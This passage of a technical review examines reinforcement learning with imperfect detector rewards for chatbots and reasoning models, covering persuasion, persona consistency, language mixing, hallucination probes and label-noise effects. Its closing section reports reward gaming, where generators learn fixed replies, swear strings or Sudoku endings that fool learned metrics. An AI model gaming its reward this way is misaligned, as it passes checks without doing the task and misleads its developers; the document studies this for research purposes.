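| Share of users who donated | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Candidates that passed | – | 83.9% | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| Candidates with a persuasion strategy | 49.2% | 41.5% | 49.6% | 51.2% |
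| Average length in tokens | 15.0 | 15.1 | 18.3 | 19.4 |

The last two columns differ only in whether the chatbot was trained on detector labels. Users found the trained chatbot more consistent and more persuasive, but also more repetitive, and fewer of them donated. The training rewarded responses that passed, but the pass rate didn't rise.

Shi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning further improves persuasiveness and consistency. Their significance tests can't show whether this training helped or did harm, because they compare the versions with and without it only with ARDM, not with each other. The version without the training was significantly better than ARDM on four measures: non-repetitiveness, overall experience, average donation and the share of donors. The trained version was significantly better than ARDM on two, persuasiveness and average donation.

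The gap in the share of donors is easy to test. With 50 users each, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.61\times0.39+0.72\times0.28}{50}}\approx 0.094.$$

The gap of 0.11 is therefore about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally persuasive chatbots would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. The 95% interval runs from 29 points in favour of the untrained version to 7 points in favour of the trained one. Detecting a true difference of 11 points with 80% probability would take about 285 users per version. (A share of 0.61 isn't possible with exactly 50 people, so the actual number for that version was probably slightly different.)

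Shi and colleagues don't publish the spread of the ratings, but their significance tests against ARDM give some idea of it. The untrained version's lead of 0.39 over ARDM in persuasiveness wasn't significant, so the trained version's further lead of 0.26 very probably isn't either. The same reasoning applies to consistency, where a gap of 0.22 wasn't significant and training added 0.19, and to non-repetitiveness, where a gap of 0.33 wasn't significant and training took away 0.28. The nine-cent difference in average donation comes to $4.50 across 50 users, which could be explained by three people giving $2 instead of 50 cents.

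So the study doesn't show whether training helped or hurt. It was also a weak test of training, because the run was short and both versions had the filter. Users hardly ever saw a flagged reply from either version, so training could improve their experience only by changing the replies that passed. The study didn't include a version with training and no filter, which would have shown whether training can replace filtering.

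The table has better evidence about the selector. Adding it to the filter raised non-repetitiveness from 3.25 to 3.78 and the average donation from $0.38 to $0.62, and required three hours of expert labelling. Using the selector's choices as a training reward failed. The filter alone did little, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the random choice among the candidates that passed. But users' ratings of repetitiveness barely changed even though the filter removed nearly all the repetition the detector could find, so the detector may have missed much of what users noticed.

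### Consistency with a character

Other experiments rewarded a chatbot for staying consistent with a description of the character it plays. They didn't include filtering as a comparison, but people judged some of the results.

The study by Mesgar and colleagues from 2020, whose search over reward weights appears above, is an early case. Their detector was a classifier trained on Dialogue NLI, with 93.6% accuracy on that dataset's most carefully labelled test pairs. The reward for consistency was the average probability that the reply followed from a fact about the character, minus twice the average probability that it contradicted one. Seven judges then labelled replies to 100 conversations, from the model before and after reinforcement learning:

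| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the character | 43.7% | 52.7% |
| Neutral | 38.6% | 33.3% |
| Contradictory | 17.7% | 14.0% |

The judges also rated the replies slightly more plausible, at 3.50 out of 5 instead of 3.33. All the changes are improvements, but 100 conversations is a small sample. If the two sets of replies were independent, the standard error would be about 7 points for the rise in consistent replies and 5 for the fall in contradictions. Using the same conversations for both models reduces these errors somewhat.

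The detector's own figures are much lower than the judges'. It found contradictions in 1.8% of pairs of a reply and a fact before training, and 1.75% after. Part of the gap arises because it counts pairs rather than replies, and each character has four or five facts. But even if every contradictory pair came from a different reply, only about 8% of replies would be contradictory, less than half of what the judges found.

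In Nie and colleagues' experiment, filtering by choosing among 40 candidate replies reduced contradictions by about a fifth, as judged by people. Mesgar and colleagues' training achieved the same relative reduction. The two studies used different models and conversations, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that training worked better.

#### Training on whole conversations

Abdulhai and colleagues trained on simulated conversations instead of single replies, so the generator had to take its own earlier remarks into account. They wanted realistic simulated users for developing other AI systems, a role that ordinary chatbots play badly. For instance, a depressed patient played by a chatbot tends to recover completely after a few kind words from the therapist.

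Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model being trained, played a patient, a student or a partner in small talk, while another model played the therapist, teacher or other partner. Llama-70B judged whether each line fitted the character description, and PPO used these judgments as rewards. In new conversations of 10 to 60 turns, the share of lines judged consistent rose by 58.5% in small talk, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients, and consistency stayed high in the longer conversations. PPO also did better than supervised fine-tuning and KTO, a method that learns from a fixed set of responses marked good or bad.

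These percentages are relative to the untrained model. In a separate test, the untrained model scored 0.62, 0.82 and 0.66, which would put the trained model at about 0.98, 0.99 and 0.90. Such high scores call for caution because they come from the judge that supplied the reward. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings of 10 dialogues supported the improvement. However, human raters agreed little on what counts as consistent. The paper gives their chance-corrected agreement as 0.06 in the text and 0.30 in a table.

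Even so, training is a good fit for simulated users, which are useful because they can produce thousands of conversations with little compute. Filtering would require the 70-billion-parameter judge to check several candidates for every line, whereas the trained 8-billion-parameter model can run without the judge.

### Scores for the impression a chatbot makes

Yoshida and colleagues tested rewards for much vaguer qualities. Their scorer rated responses on twelve aspects of a conversation, including empathy, trust and naturalness. They trained two Japanese chatbots, calm and youri, on each aspect separately, using both PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO). For DPO, the model writes two responses, the scorer picks the better one, and training makes that response more probable relative to the other. DPO's training data therefore come from the same kind of selection that a filter makes.

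One person rated the naturalness of 100 responses for each aspect, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives averages over the twelve aspects, with the scorer's ratings on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Chatbot and method | Change in the scorer's rating | Human naturalness rating, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| calm, PPO | +0.01 | 2.47, 2.58 |
| calm, DPO | +0.58 | 2.47, 2.74 |
| youri, PPO | −0.04 | 2.08, 1.80 |
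| youri, DPO | +0.41 | 2.08, 2.04 |

DPO reliably raised the scores it trained on, but PPO didn't. PPO also raised youri's perplexity from 22 to 914 with the reward for making conversation easy, so the model was producing text the original would almost never write.

Human ratings only partly followed the scores. DPO made calm sound more natural under eleven of the twelve rewards, but youri under only six. The reward for naturalness was among the less useful ones. With DPO, it raised calm's human naturalness rating by 0.17 and lowered youri's by 0.04, while the reward for trust raised them by 0.59 and 0.29. This fits the suspicion that the scorer had not learned to separate the twelve qualities.

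The rater also ranked the responses by how strongly they showed the rewarded quality, ignoring naturalness. The results were better on this measure. When DPO trained calm for empathy, the trained model's responses ranked at least as high as the original's 84% of the time. With only one rater, small differences mean little. The same untrained youri model received average naturalness ratings from 1.91 to 2.33 across the twelve batches.

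In *LSTDial*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2024) combined several scores in one reward. They first fine-tuned on scores for fluency, relevance and diversity, passing the gradient straight through the frozen scoring models. They then used reinforcement learning with a simulated user, mainly rewarding engagement, coherence and informativeness. Three annotators rated 100 responses from PLATO, a 132-million-parameter dialogue model, on a scale from 1 to 3. Ratings rose for all six qualities, by between 0.14 (informativeness) and 0.83 (engagement).

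This is surprising because the six scores correlated with the annotators' ratings at only 0.24 to 0.48. Evidently, even weak detectors can help improve a generator. Length may explain part of the improvement, though, since the trained model's responses were about a third longer and longer replies can seem more engaging. The gains were also smaller with a better starting model. With a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, perplexity improved only from 6.41 to 6.38, and most measures of word overlap and variety improved slightly.

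### Language rewards in large reasoning models

Developers of large models use detector rewards to stop other rewards from causing side effects. For example, rewarding a model only for correct answers can make it switch languages in the middle of its reasoning, because the reward doesn't penalize switching.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of its language score, the reward for reasoning in the target language, in which DeepSeek-AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency remained stable with the score, but without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The model trained with the score was about as accurate on mathematics and slightly worse at coding. DeepSeek-AI kept the reward because people find single-language reasoning easier to read.

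Filtering would be a poor substitute here. A reasoning trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so discarding one for a few foreign words wastes a lot of generated text. If the model mixes languages more often as training continues, the filter also has to discard a growing share of traces.

The reward reduced language mixing, but *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that the finished DeepSeek-R1 still mixes languages. The result also depends on the detector. Another model, M-Thinker, was trained with a reward that included a yes-or-no verdict from a standard language-detection tool. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that M-Thinker's reasoning often contained many Chinese and English words even when it was supposed to be in another language.

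Language mixing may not always be a defect. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that restricting a model to one language as it writes significantly lowered accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with unrestricted responses. Using a small probe to predict whether each possible switch would help worked better than forbidding all switches. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) reports that a strict prompt and a language reward during training each reduced performance. Since response-time restrictions and training rewards reduce performance similarly, the loss probably comes from keeping to one language rather than from how this is enforced.

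*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* reports better results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese when the model had to reason in Latin or Chinese script. A reward for matching the user's language would instead encourage the model to reason in the language of the question.

The clearest result on repetition from a large-model developer is in *Qwen-Scope*, where adding one deliberately repetitive response to each training group made endless loops much rarer. The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show how well filtering would have worked.

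### Training and checking with the same probes

Prasad and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they used the same probes during training and while the model answered questions. They aimed to reduce false claims in long factual answers. The questions came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. A typical answer contained 64 checkable claims.

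Training lasted 360 steps. The reward applied to the model's retractions and corrections of suspect claims, with a constraint to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of 60 to 40. Without it, the model might have retracted everything, since admitting doubt is easier than supplying the right fact.

When the full system answers a question, it works as follows:

1. The probes trigger a check of any claim that they give a probability above 0.7 of being false.
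2. In a separate context, the model makes 32 attempts at dealing with the claim, each time choosing an action and writing the necessary text.
3. A majority vote among the 32 attempts decides the action, and the reward probes pick the best attempt of that type.
4. The chosen text goes into the answer, and the model continues writing from there.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, checked the finished answers. The full system had 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections and retractions into the text, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 came from the corrections and retractions resolving the claims they addressed.

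The results for partial versions of the system are more useful for choosing between training and checking:

| Version | Reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model without probes | 10% |
| Original model with probes, corrections inserted | about 31% |
| Trained model with probes, corrections kept separate | 31% |
| Trained model with probes, corrections inserted | 58% |

Checking alone removed about 31% of hallucinations and training alone about 10%, so checking would be the better choice for a builder who could use only one. If the two effects were independent, together they would remove 38%, but the combination removed 20 points more than that. The difference presumably comes mostly from training the model to write better corrections, which is what the training rewarded. Choosing the best of 32 attempts also contributes, although Prasad and colleagues found that the system did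 only slightly worse without it.

The 35 points from insertion don't depend on the probes changing the model. A language model continues in the style of the text so far, and text that contains corrections seems to make it more careful. The model also makes fewer claims, 59 per answer instead of 64, but this 7% reduction explains only a small part of the effect.

#### How well the probes worked in use

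In validation, the probe that classifies claims had an AUC of 0.94, meaning it scored a randomly chosen false claim higher than a randomly chosen supported one 94% of the time. In the full system, its precision was 0.85 but its recall was only 0.56, so it missed 44% of hallucinations.

AUC covers every possible threshold, while recall depends on the threshold used. The threshold here, 0.7, is fairly strict, and Prasad and colleagues didn't tune it for this test. A lower one would catch more hallucinations but also flag more true claims. The test was also harder than validation because the probe read the trained model's activations instead of the original model's, and it relied on another probe to find the claims, whereas in validation Gemini had already marked them.

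Of every 100 hallucinations, the system caught 56. It corrected about 12 of these, properly retracted 20 and mishandled the other 24. Better detection alone would therefore leave many hallucinations uncorrected, because the model often can't give the right answer even when the probe has found the mistake.

One limitation is that Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and evaluated the results, using the same prompts and tools, so any systematic mistakes it makes could affect both. Prasad and colleagues audited a number of labels by hand to guard against this. The test is still less circular than one that reuses the probes that supplied the reward, because Gemini is separate from them.

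Training did little damage elsewhere. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made as many claims as the original, so it wasn't avoiding errors by saying less. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred its answers 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within about one point, except for a two-point fall on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Inserting corrections was riskier because, in rare cases, repeated or severe interventions made the rest of the answer degenerate.

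The probes also ranked interventions better than the model that contained them. When the original Gemma model, with no further training, wrote 256 possible interventions for each hallucination, using the probes to pick the best one resolved nearly 15 percentage points more hallucinations than using Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10.

Rewards from the probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with the $344,000 that Prasad and colleagues estimate for Gemini with web search.

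## How random labelling errors change what the generator learns

Prasad and colleagues' probes missed many hallucinations, yet training with them still improved the generator. An inaccurate detector can therefore provide a useful reward, and its usefulness depends partly on whether its errors are random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is sound. A detector with random errors is equally likely to flag any sound response and equally likely to miss any defective one. The generator can learn to cause errors that depend on wording or format, but not random ones.

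### The reward gap shrinks by J

Let $a$ be the false-accept rate and $r$ the false-reject rate. A pass earns $R_{\text{pass}}$ and a flag earns $R_{\text{flag}}$. The expected rewards are then

$$\text{sound: } (1-r)R_{\text{pass}}+rR_{\text{flag}},\qquad \text{defective: } aR_{\text{pass}}+(1-a)R_{\text{flag}}.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$(1-a-r)(R_{\text{pass}}-R_{\text{flag}})=J\Delta,$$

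where $\Delta$ is the gap that a perfect detector would produce. With rewards of 2 and −2 and a $J$ of 0.75, the generator trains on average as if the gap were 3 instead of 4.

The effect on the final defect rate depends on the KL penalty. If training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the best possible generator multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the original defect rate is $p_0$, the final rate $p$ satisfies

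$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{-J\Delta/\beta}.$$

$J$ and $\beta$ appear only as the ratio $J/\beta$. A detector with random errors therefore gives the same result as a perfect detector with a stronger KL penalty, $\beta/J$.

The table gives illustrative results for an original defect rate of 10%, a reward gap of 4 and a $\beta$ of 2. Some rows use the $J$ of detectors described earlier, whose real errors are not purely random.

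| Detector | $J$ | Defect rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 as a judge of contradictions | 0.79 | 2.2% |
| Catches 80% of defects, wrongly flags 5% of sound responses | 0.75 | 2.4% |
| The word-overlap detector that misses 40% of repetitions | 0.57 | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge of contradictions | 0.07 | 8.8% |
| Uninformative | 0 | 10% |
| Slightly misleading | −0.1 | 11.9% |

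A builder who knows $J$ can undo the loss by dividing the reward gap by $J$. With a $J$ of 0.75, a gap of 5.33 brings the defect rate back to 1.5%. If the errors are random, this correction does no harm at the optimum. But it also amplifies any error that isn't random, which is a good reason not to use it with a poorly understood detector.

### Flags become less accurate as training succeeds

Because fewer flags are right when a defect is rare, their accuracy falls during training even if the detector's error rates stay the same. Take the detector with a $J$ of 0.75 in the table, and suppose that training reduces repetition from 8% of responses to 2%. These numbers are again illustrative:

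| Share of responses that repeat | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6.4% | 4.6% | 58% |
| 2% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 25% |

By the end of training, when only 2% of responses are repetitions, three out of four penalties fall on sound responses. The average update still discourages repetition, because the detector flags 80% of repetitions and only 5% of sound responses. But the generator needs many samples before that difference stands out. At the 2% rate, a run the size of DialGAIL's would contain about 56 correct flags and 172 wrong ones.

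*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) contrasts training on noisy rewards with choosing the highest-scoring of several answers. Training averages the rewards over a group, while choosing the top answer depends on the part of the ranking where candidates are closest together and errors matter most.

False rejects also slow the last stage of training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO without a KL penalty. Doubling the length of a long run cuts the remaining defect rate to a quarter if the detector never flags a sound response, but only to half if it has any false rejects. Without false rejects, flags become rare as defects disappear, and GRPO magnifies the few that remain by dividing by the shrinking standard deviation of the rewards. False rejects limit this effect by keeping flags from becoming rare.

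### More than two labels

Shi and colleagues' reward table also separates responses with a persuasion strategy from plain ones. For graded labels like these, a builder needs the probability of each label for each true class. The expected reward is the average of the reward values, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the strategy classifier fires on 70% of strategic responses and 30% of plain ones (all the percentages here are illustrative):

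| True class | "Strategy" (3) | "Plain pass" (2) | "Repetition" (−2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 70% | 30% | 0% | 2.7 |
| Plain | 30% | 70% | 0% | 2.3 |
| Repetitive | 10% | 10% | 80% | −1.1 |

The one-point premium for a strategy has shrunk to 0.4, which is the strategy classifier's $J$. Errors in the repetition detector can remove the premium entirely, even when the strategy classifier is perfect. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 20% of strategic responses and no plain ones. A strategic response then earns $0.8\times3+0.2\times(-2)=2$ on average, the same as a plain one. With the weaker classifier in the table, a false-reject rate of only 8.5% on strategic responses would cancel the premium, and anything higher would train the generator to stop persuading.

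An overall false-reject rate would hide this. If half of the sound responses were strategic, the overall rate in the 20% case would be only 10%.

### Training with J above, at and below zero

Rad and colleagues tested the role of $J$ by deliberately corrupting a reliable reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO to write Python programs, using 10,239 problems, eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs of 1,410 steps.

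| $J$ | False accepts | False rejects | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change clearly reverses at $J = 0$. A $J$ of −0.1 destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems, although the formula above gives only a small rise in defects for the same $J$. The effect was larger because Rad and colleagues used no KL penalty, which would have held the model near its starting point.

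Their theory also predicts that noise affects only the speed of learning, so that any positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect detector. The experiment doesn't establish this, because none of the noisy runs caught up within 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where longer runs would end.

#### Which kind of error costs more

At a $J$ of 0.3, false accepts did more harm than false rejects. Rad and colleagues cite their result about the last stage of training as support, but that result supports the opposite conclusion, because false rejects are what slow learning at that stage. These models also never reached that stage, as they still failed more than 80% of the problems.

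Another of their formulas explains the finding better. In large groups, GRPO's average advantage gap between good and bad responses is

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

where $q$ is the share of responses that the detector passes. When most responses are wrong, as here, many false accepts bring $q$ closer to one half and shrink the gap. Many false rejects make passes rarer, and the few remaining passes get large advantages. At the start of this experiment, the formula gives gaps of 0.7 with the false accepts and 1.6 with the false rejects. In groups of eight the difference is much smaller, but in the same direction.

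The order reverses when most responses are sound, as in the donation chatbot. With 10% defects and a $J$ of 0.75, the gap is 2.8 if all the errors are false accepts and 1.6 if they are all false rejects.

Other experiments have given conflicting results about which error is worse. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports that 10% false rejects lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks from 48.4 to 47.8, while 10% false accepts lowered it to 46.8. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that false rejects were worse for two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Starting accuracy may explain some of the difference, since GSM8K is easy and more of the answers were probably right at the start of training.

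### High tolerance and lasting losses

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found a high tolerance for labelling errors in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems, again without a KL penalty. For a random 40% of questions, they reversed the rewards of all four responses, so wrong answers earned 1 and right answers 0. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for the model trained with correct rewards. Training failed when they reversed the rewards for 50% of questions, which makes $J$ zero.

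El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found much larger losses. They flipped the verdicts on individual responses and trained with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows final accuracy in percent. The "corrected" columns use a method described below.

| Model and test | No noise | $J=0.7$ | Corrected | $J=0.3$ | Corrected |
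|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 43.3 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 45.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

Qwen3-4B lost more than half of its accuracy at a $J$ of 0.3, while Llama-3.2-3B hardly changed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, attributes most such contradictions to differences in the noise, the training set-up and the model.

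#### The type of noise

Lv and colleagues reversed the labels on all of a question's responses because they expected flips on individual responses only to slow training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) suggests that individual flips do more harm. With Qwen3 8B on coding problems, noise that affected whole groups of responses lowered performance by less than one percentage point at rates up to 20%, and by 2.0 points at 30%. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping the labels on 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

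GRPO normalises rewards within each group of responses, which probably explains why an error in one label can do more harm than an error shared by the whole group. If ten responses are all correct and the verifier marks all ten wrong, their rewards are still equal and the generator learns nothing from them. If the verifier marks only one wrong, that response gets an advantage of −3 even though it is correct.

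Wrong answer keys are another type of noise. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training with the model's own wrong answers as the reference. Gupta and Joshi put the average loss at 1.5 points with 10% wrong references and 9.8 points with 100%. These errors aren't random, because they reward the mistakes the model tends to make.

#### The training budget and the KL penalty

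Rad and colleagues' theory assumes unlimited training without a KL penalty. With $\beta=0$, the strengthened penalty $\beta/J$ is also zero, so every positive $J$ leads to the same end point. El Mansouri and colleagues prove for GRPO that with any positive $\beta$, a lower $J$ leads to a worse end point. Their experiments used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, both of which can make the loss from labelling errors last. They also left out PPO's clipping. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points.

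*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computation can make up for labelling errors. The extra computation brought sharply diminishing returns and did not close the accuracy gap. However, it was used to generate more responses per question, which makes each update less noisy but doesn't move the generator further, as more updates would. The experiment therefore only partly tests the theory.

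Egashira and colleagues flipped 20% or 50% of the verdicts on either right or wrong answers in an arithmetic task. In most cases, training was slower but reached a similar accuracy. Gupta and Joshi list one exception, in which the model OLMo3-7B had a lower final result when 50% of right answers were marked wrong.

#### The model

When Lv and colleagues reversed the labels for 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed, even though $J$ was still 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels corrupted, while Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50%. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also links tolerance of labelling errors to how good the model already is at the task.

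A model that can already solve the problems may need little information from the reward. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, and it still reached 70.21% on MATH-500 before declining. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. $J$ was zero, so the random rewards carried no information about which answers were right. The test problems may have been in that model's training data, and other model families gained little or got worse. High tolerance of labelling errors on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector is good enough for another task.

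### Correcting for known error rates

If the builder has measured both error rates, the rewards can allow for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces rewards of 1 and 0 with values that are right on average:

$$\text{pass: }\frac{1-a}{J},\qquad \text{flag: }\frac{-a}{J}.$$

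For the detector that misses 20% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of sound responses, the corrected rewards are 1.07 for a response that passes and −0.27 for one that is flagged. A sound response then receives $0.95\times1.07-0.05\times0.27\approx1$ on average, and a defective one receives 0. When $J$, which is one minus the two error rates, is small, the corrected rewards become very large in magnitude and the updates very noisy.

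Their forward correction needs only the false-reject rate, $r$. One rate can be enough because, if each pass has a weight of $r$ and each flag a weight of $-(1-r)$, the weights of a sound response average $(1-r)r-r(1-r)=0$ and those of a defective response average $-J$. The false-accept rate affects how strongly the update discourages defective responses, but not the update's direction. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-reject rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. With real verifiers, Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based reward.

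The backward correction only rescales and shifts the two rewards, so GRPO's normalisation cancels it unless the builder applies it after normalising. Without a KL penalty, dividing by $J$ does little more than raise the learning rate. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction this way. With a KL penalty, the division restores the intended balance between reward and penalty.

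With graded labels, however, the correction changes the ratios between rewards. In the earlier example, values of 3.75 for "strategy" and 1.25 for "plain pass" restore the intended averages of 3 and 2. Normalisation doesn't cancel this change as long as the table has a third value, such as one for repetition.

El Mansouri and colleagues combine the backward correction with an estimate of the standard deviation the rewards would have without noise. In the table above, the correction helped in every row but rarely recovered all of the loss. They also tested it with real reward models, estimating the error rates from 747 right answers and 747 that they deliberately corrupted. One reward model wrongly accepted 2% of the corrupted answers and wrongly rejected 39% of the right ones. Correcting for this raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%, their largest gain. Corrupted answers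 may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, so these error rates are probably somewhat optimistic.

Their results also indicate how much accuracy can vary by chance. In one comparison, they applied the correction but kept GRPO's usual normalisation, which they argue should change nothing. Accuracy went from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. If two equivalent methods can differ by almost 4 points, a gain of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence of a real improvement.

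Corrections also depend on the errors being random. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on answer keys built from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. *When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) compares noise correction with a method that uses only a selection of the verifier's verdicts. The selective method was 1.6 to 2.0 points more accurate under all five kinds of noise tested, including errors that two verifiers shared.

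### Evidence outside mathematics and code

Nearly all of these experiments concern mathematics or code rather than dialogue. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. A donation chatbot differs in that most of its replies are already sound when training starts, so false rejects make up a large share of the flags from the first step. It also has no answer key for checking whether a training run with noisy labels has recovered.

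Lv and colleagues ran one test with open-ended requests for help, many of them mid-conversation. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with reward models that were 85%, 75% or 65% accurate at telling which of two responses was more helpful. On 200 requests judged by GPT-4o, the model trained with the 85% reward model had a net lead of only 4 percentage points over the one trained with the 75% reward model. The model trained with the 65% reward model was much worse. On balanced test data, those accuracies correspond to a $J$ of about 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so quality dropped well before $J$ reached zero. The reward models were trained networks whose mistakes were probably not random, which may be why the weakest one did so much worse than its $J$ alone would suggest.

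## How the generator learns to exploit detector errors

Shi and colleagues first tried to reward persuasiveness directly by rewarding the candidates their selector picked. The selector agreed with the expert it imitated 79.4% of the time, but it tended to favour common sentences, and the generator ended up always writing them. They dropped this reward and used the repetition and inconsistency labels instead, after noticing that having more candidates pass these checks led to more persuasive replies.

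The selector was 79.4% accurate, but its errors favoured a kind of text that the generator could easily produce. An *exploitable error* is one triggered by a property of the text, such as a word, a format or a familiar phrase, that the generator can learn to produce. Random errors would have been less of a problem. With equal accuracy on good and bad replies, $J$ would be about 0.59, which mostly weakens the reward.

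Even a small bias can be enough. Suppose a stock sentence has a probability $p$ of 0.1% in some context, and the selector's bias earns it one more reward point than any other reply. Under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the best possible generator gives it the probability

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

With $\beta=0.5$, the sentence's share of replies rises from 0.1% to only 0.7%. It reaches 13% with $\beta=0.2$, 50% with $\beta$ at about 0.145, and 96% with $\beta=0.1$. A sentence that starts at 1% reaches 50% at a $\beta$ of 0.22, so as $\beta$ is lowered, sentences that were more common to begin with reach half of all replies first.

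Training also speeds up as it approaches this point. At first, only about one in a hundred groups of ten candidates contains the stock sentence. When a candidate does contain it, that candidate tends to get a higher reward than the others. This makes the sentence more likely, so later groups contain it more often.

The repetition detector would have missed most of this, because DialGAIL continues every training conversation with the human reply rather than the generator's. The generator could write the same sentence at every turn, and the detector would flag it only if the human persuader had already said something similar.

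### Earlier cases in dialogue and translation

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) caused this kind of failure on purpose. They used each of six automatic metrics that predict how good a reply is as the reward for Blenderbot, a chatbot from 2020. They tested each metric on three collections of conversations, for 18 combinations in total.

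In 13 of the 18 combinations, the chatbot ended up giving one fixed reply whatever the user had said. In three it copied parts of the conversation, and in two it filled a template with words from the conversation. These replies scored higher than human replies in 15 combinations. The most extreme case was a string of swear words and asterisks, which scored 0.81 on a metric where human replies averaged 0.002.

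Most of the fixed replies were ordinary sentences. In conversations about emotional experiences, one metric led the chatbot to say it was sorry and ask what had happened. That reply suits many such conversations and is a fault only because the chatbot gives it every time, so a detector that labels one reply at a time is unlikely to flag it.

Deriu and colleagues ran each combination ten times and reported the highest-scoring run, and their published algorithm has no KL penalty. The experiment therefore shows that all of these metrics could be exploited, but not how often this would happen in ordinary training.

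In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) studied where exploitable errors come from. They used Sudoku because a program can check whether a finished grid is valid. A small model received the first part of a grid and wrote the rest, and a classifier trained on labelled grids supplied the reward.

One cause is labelling errors in the training data. Out of a million training grids, 500 invalid ones were labelled as valid, and these were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier therefore learned to treat a final 7 as a sign that a grid was valid. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7. The same 500 errors would probably have had almost no effect if they had been spread over random grids.

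A second cause is an accidental correlation in the data. In another version, nearly all the invalid training grids had a repeated number among their last nine numbers, so the classifier learned to look for that. The generator learned to avoid repeats there and got the rest of the grid wrong.

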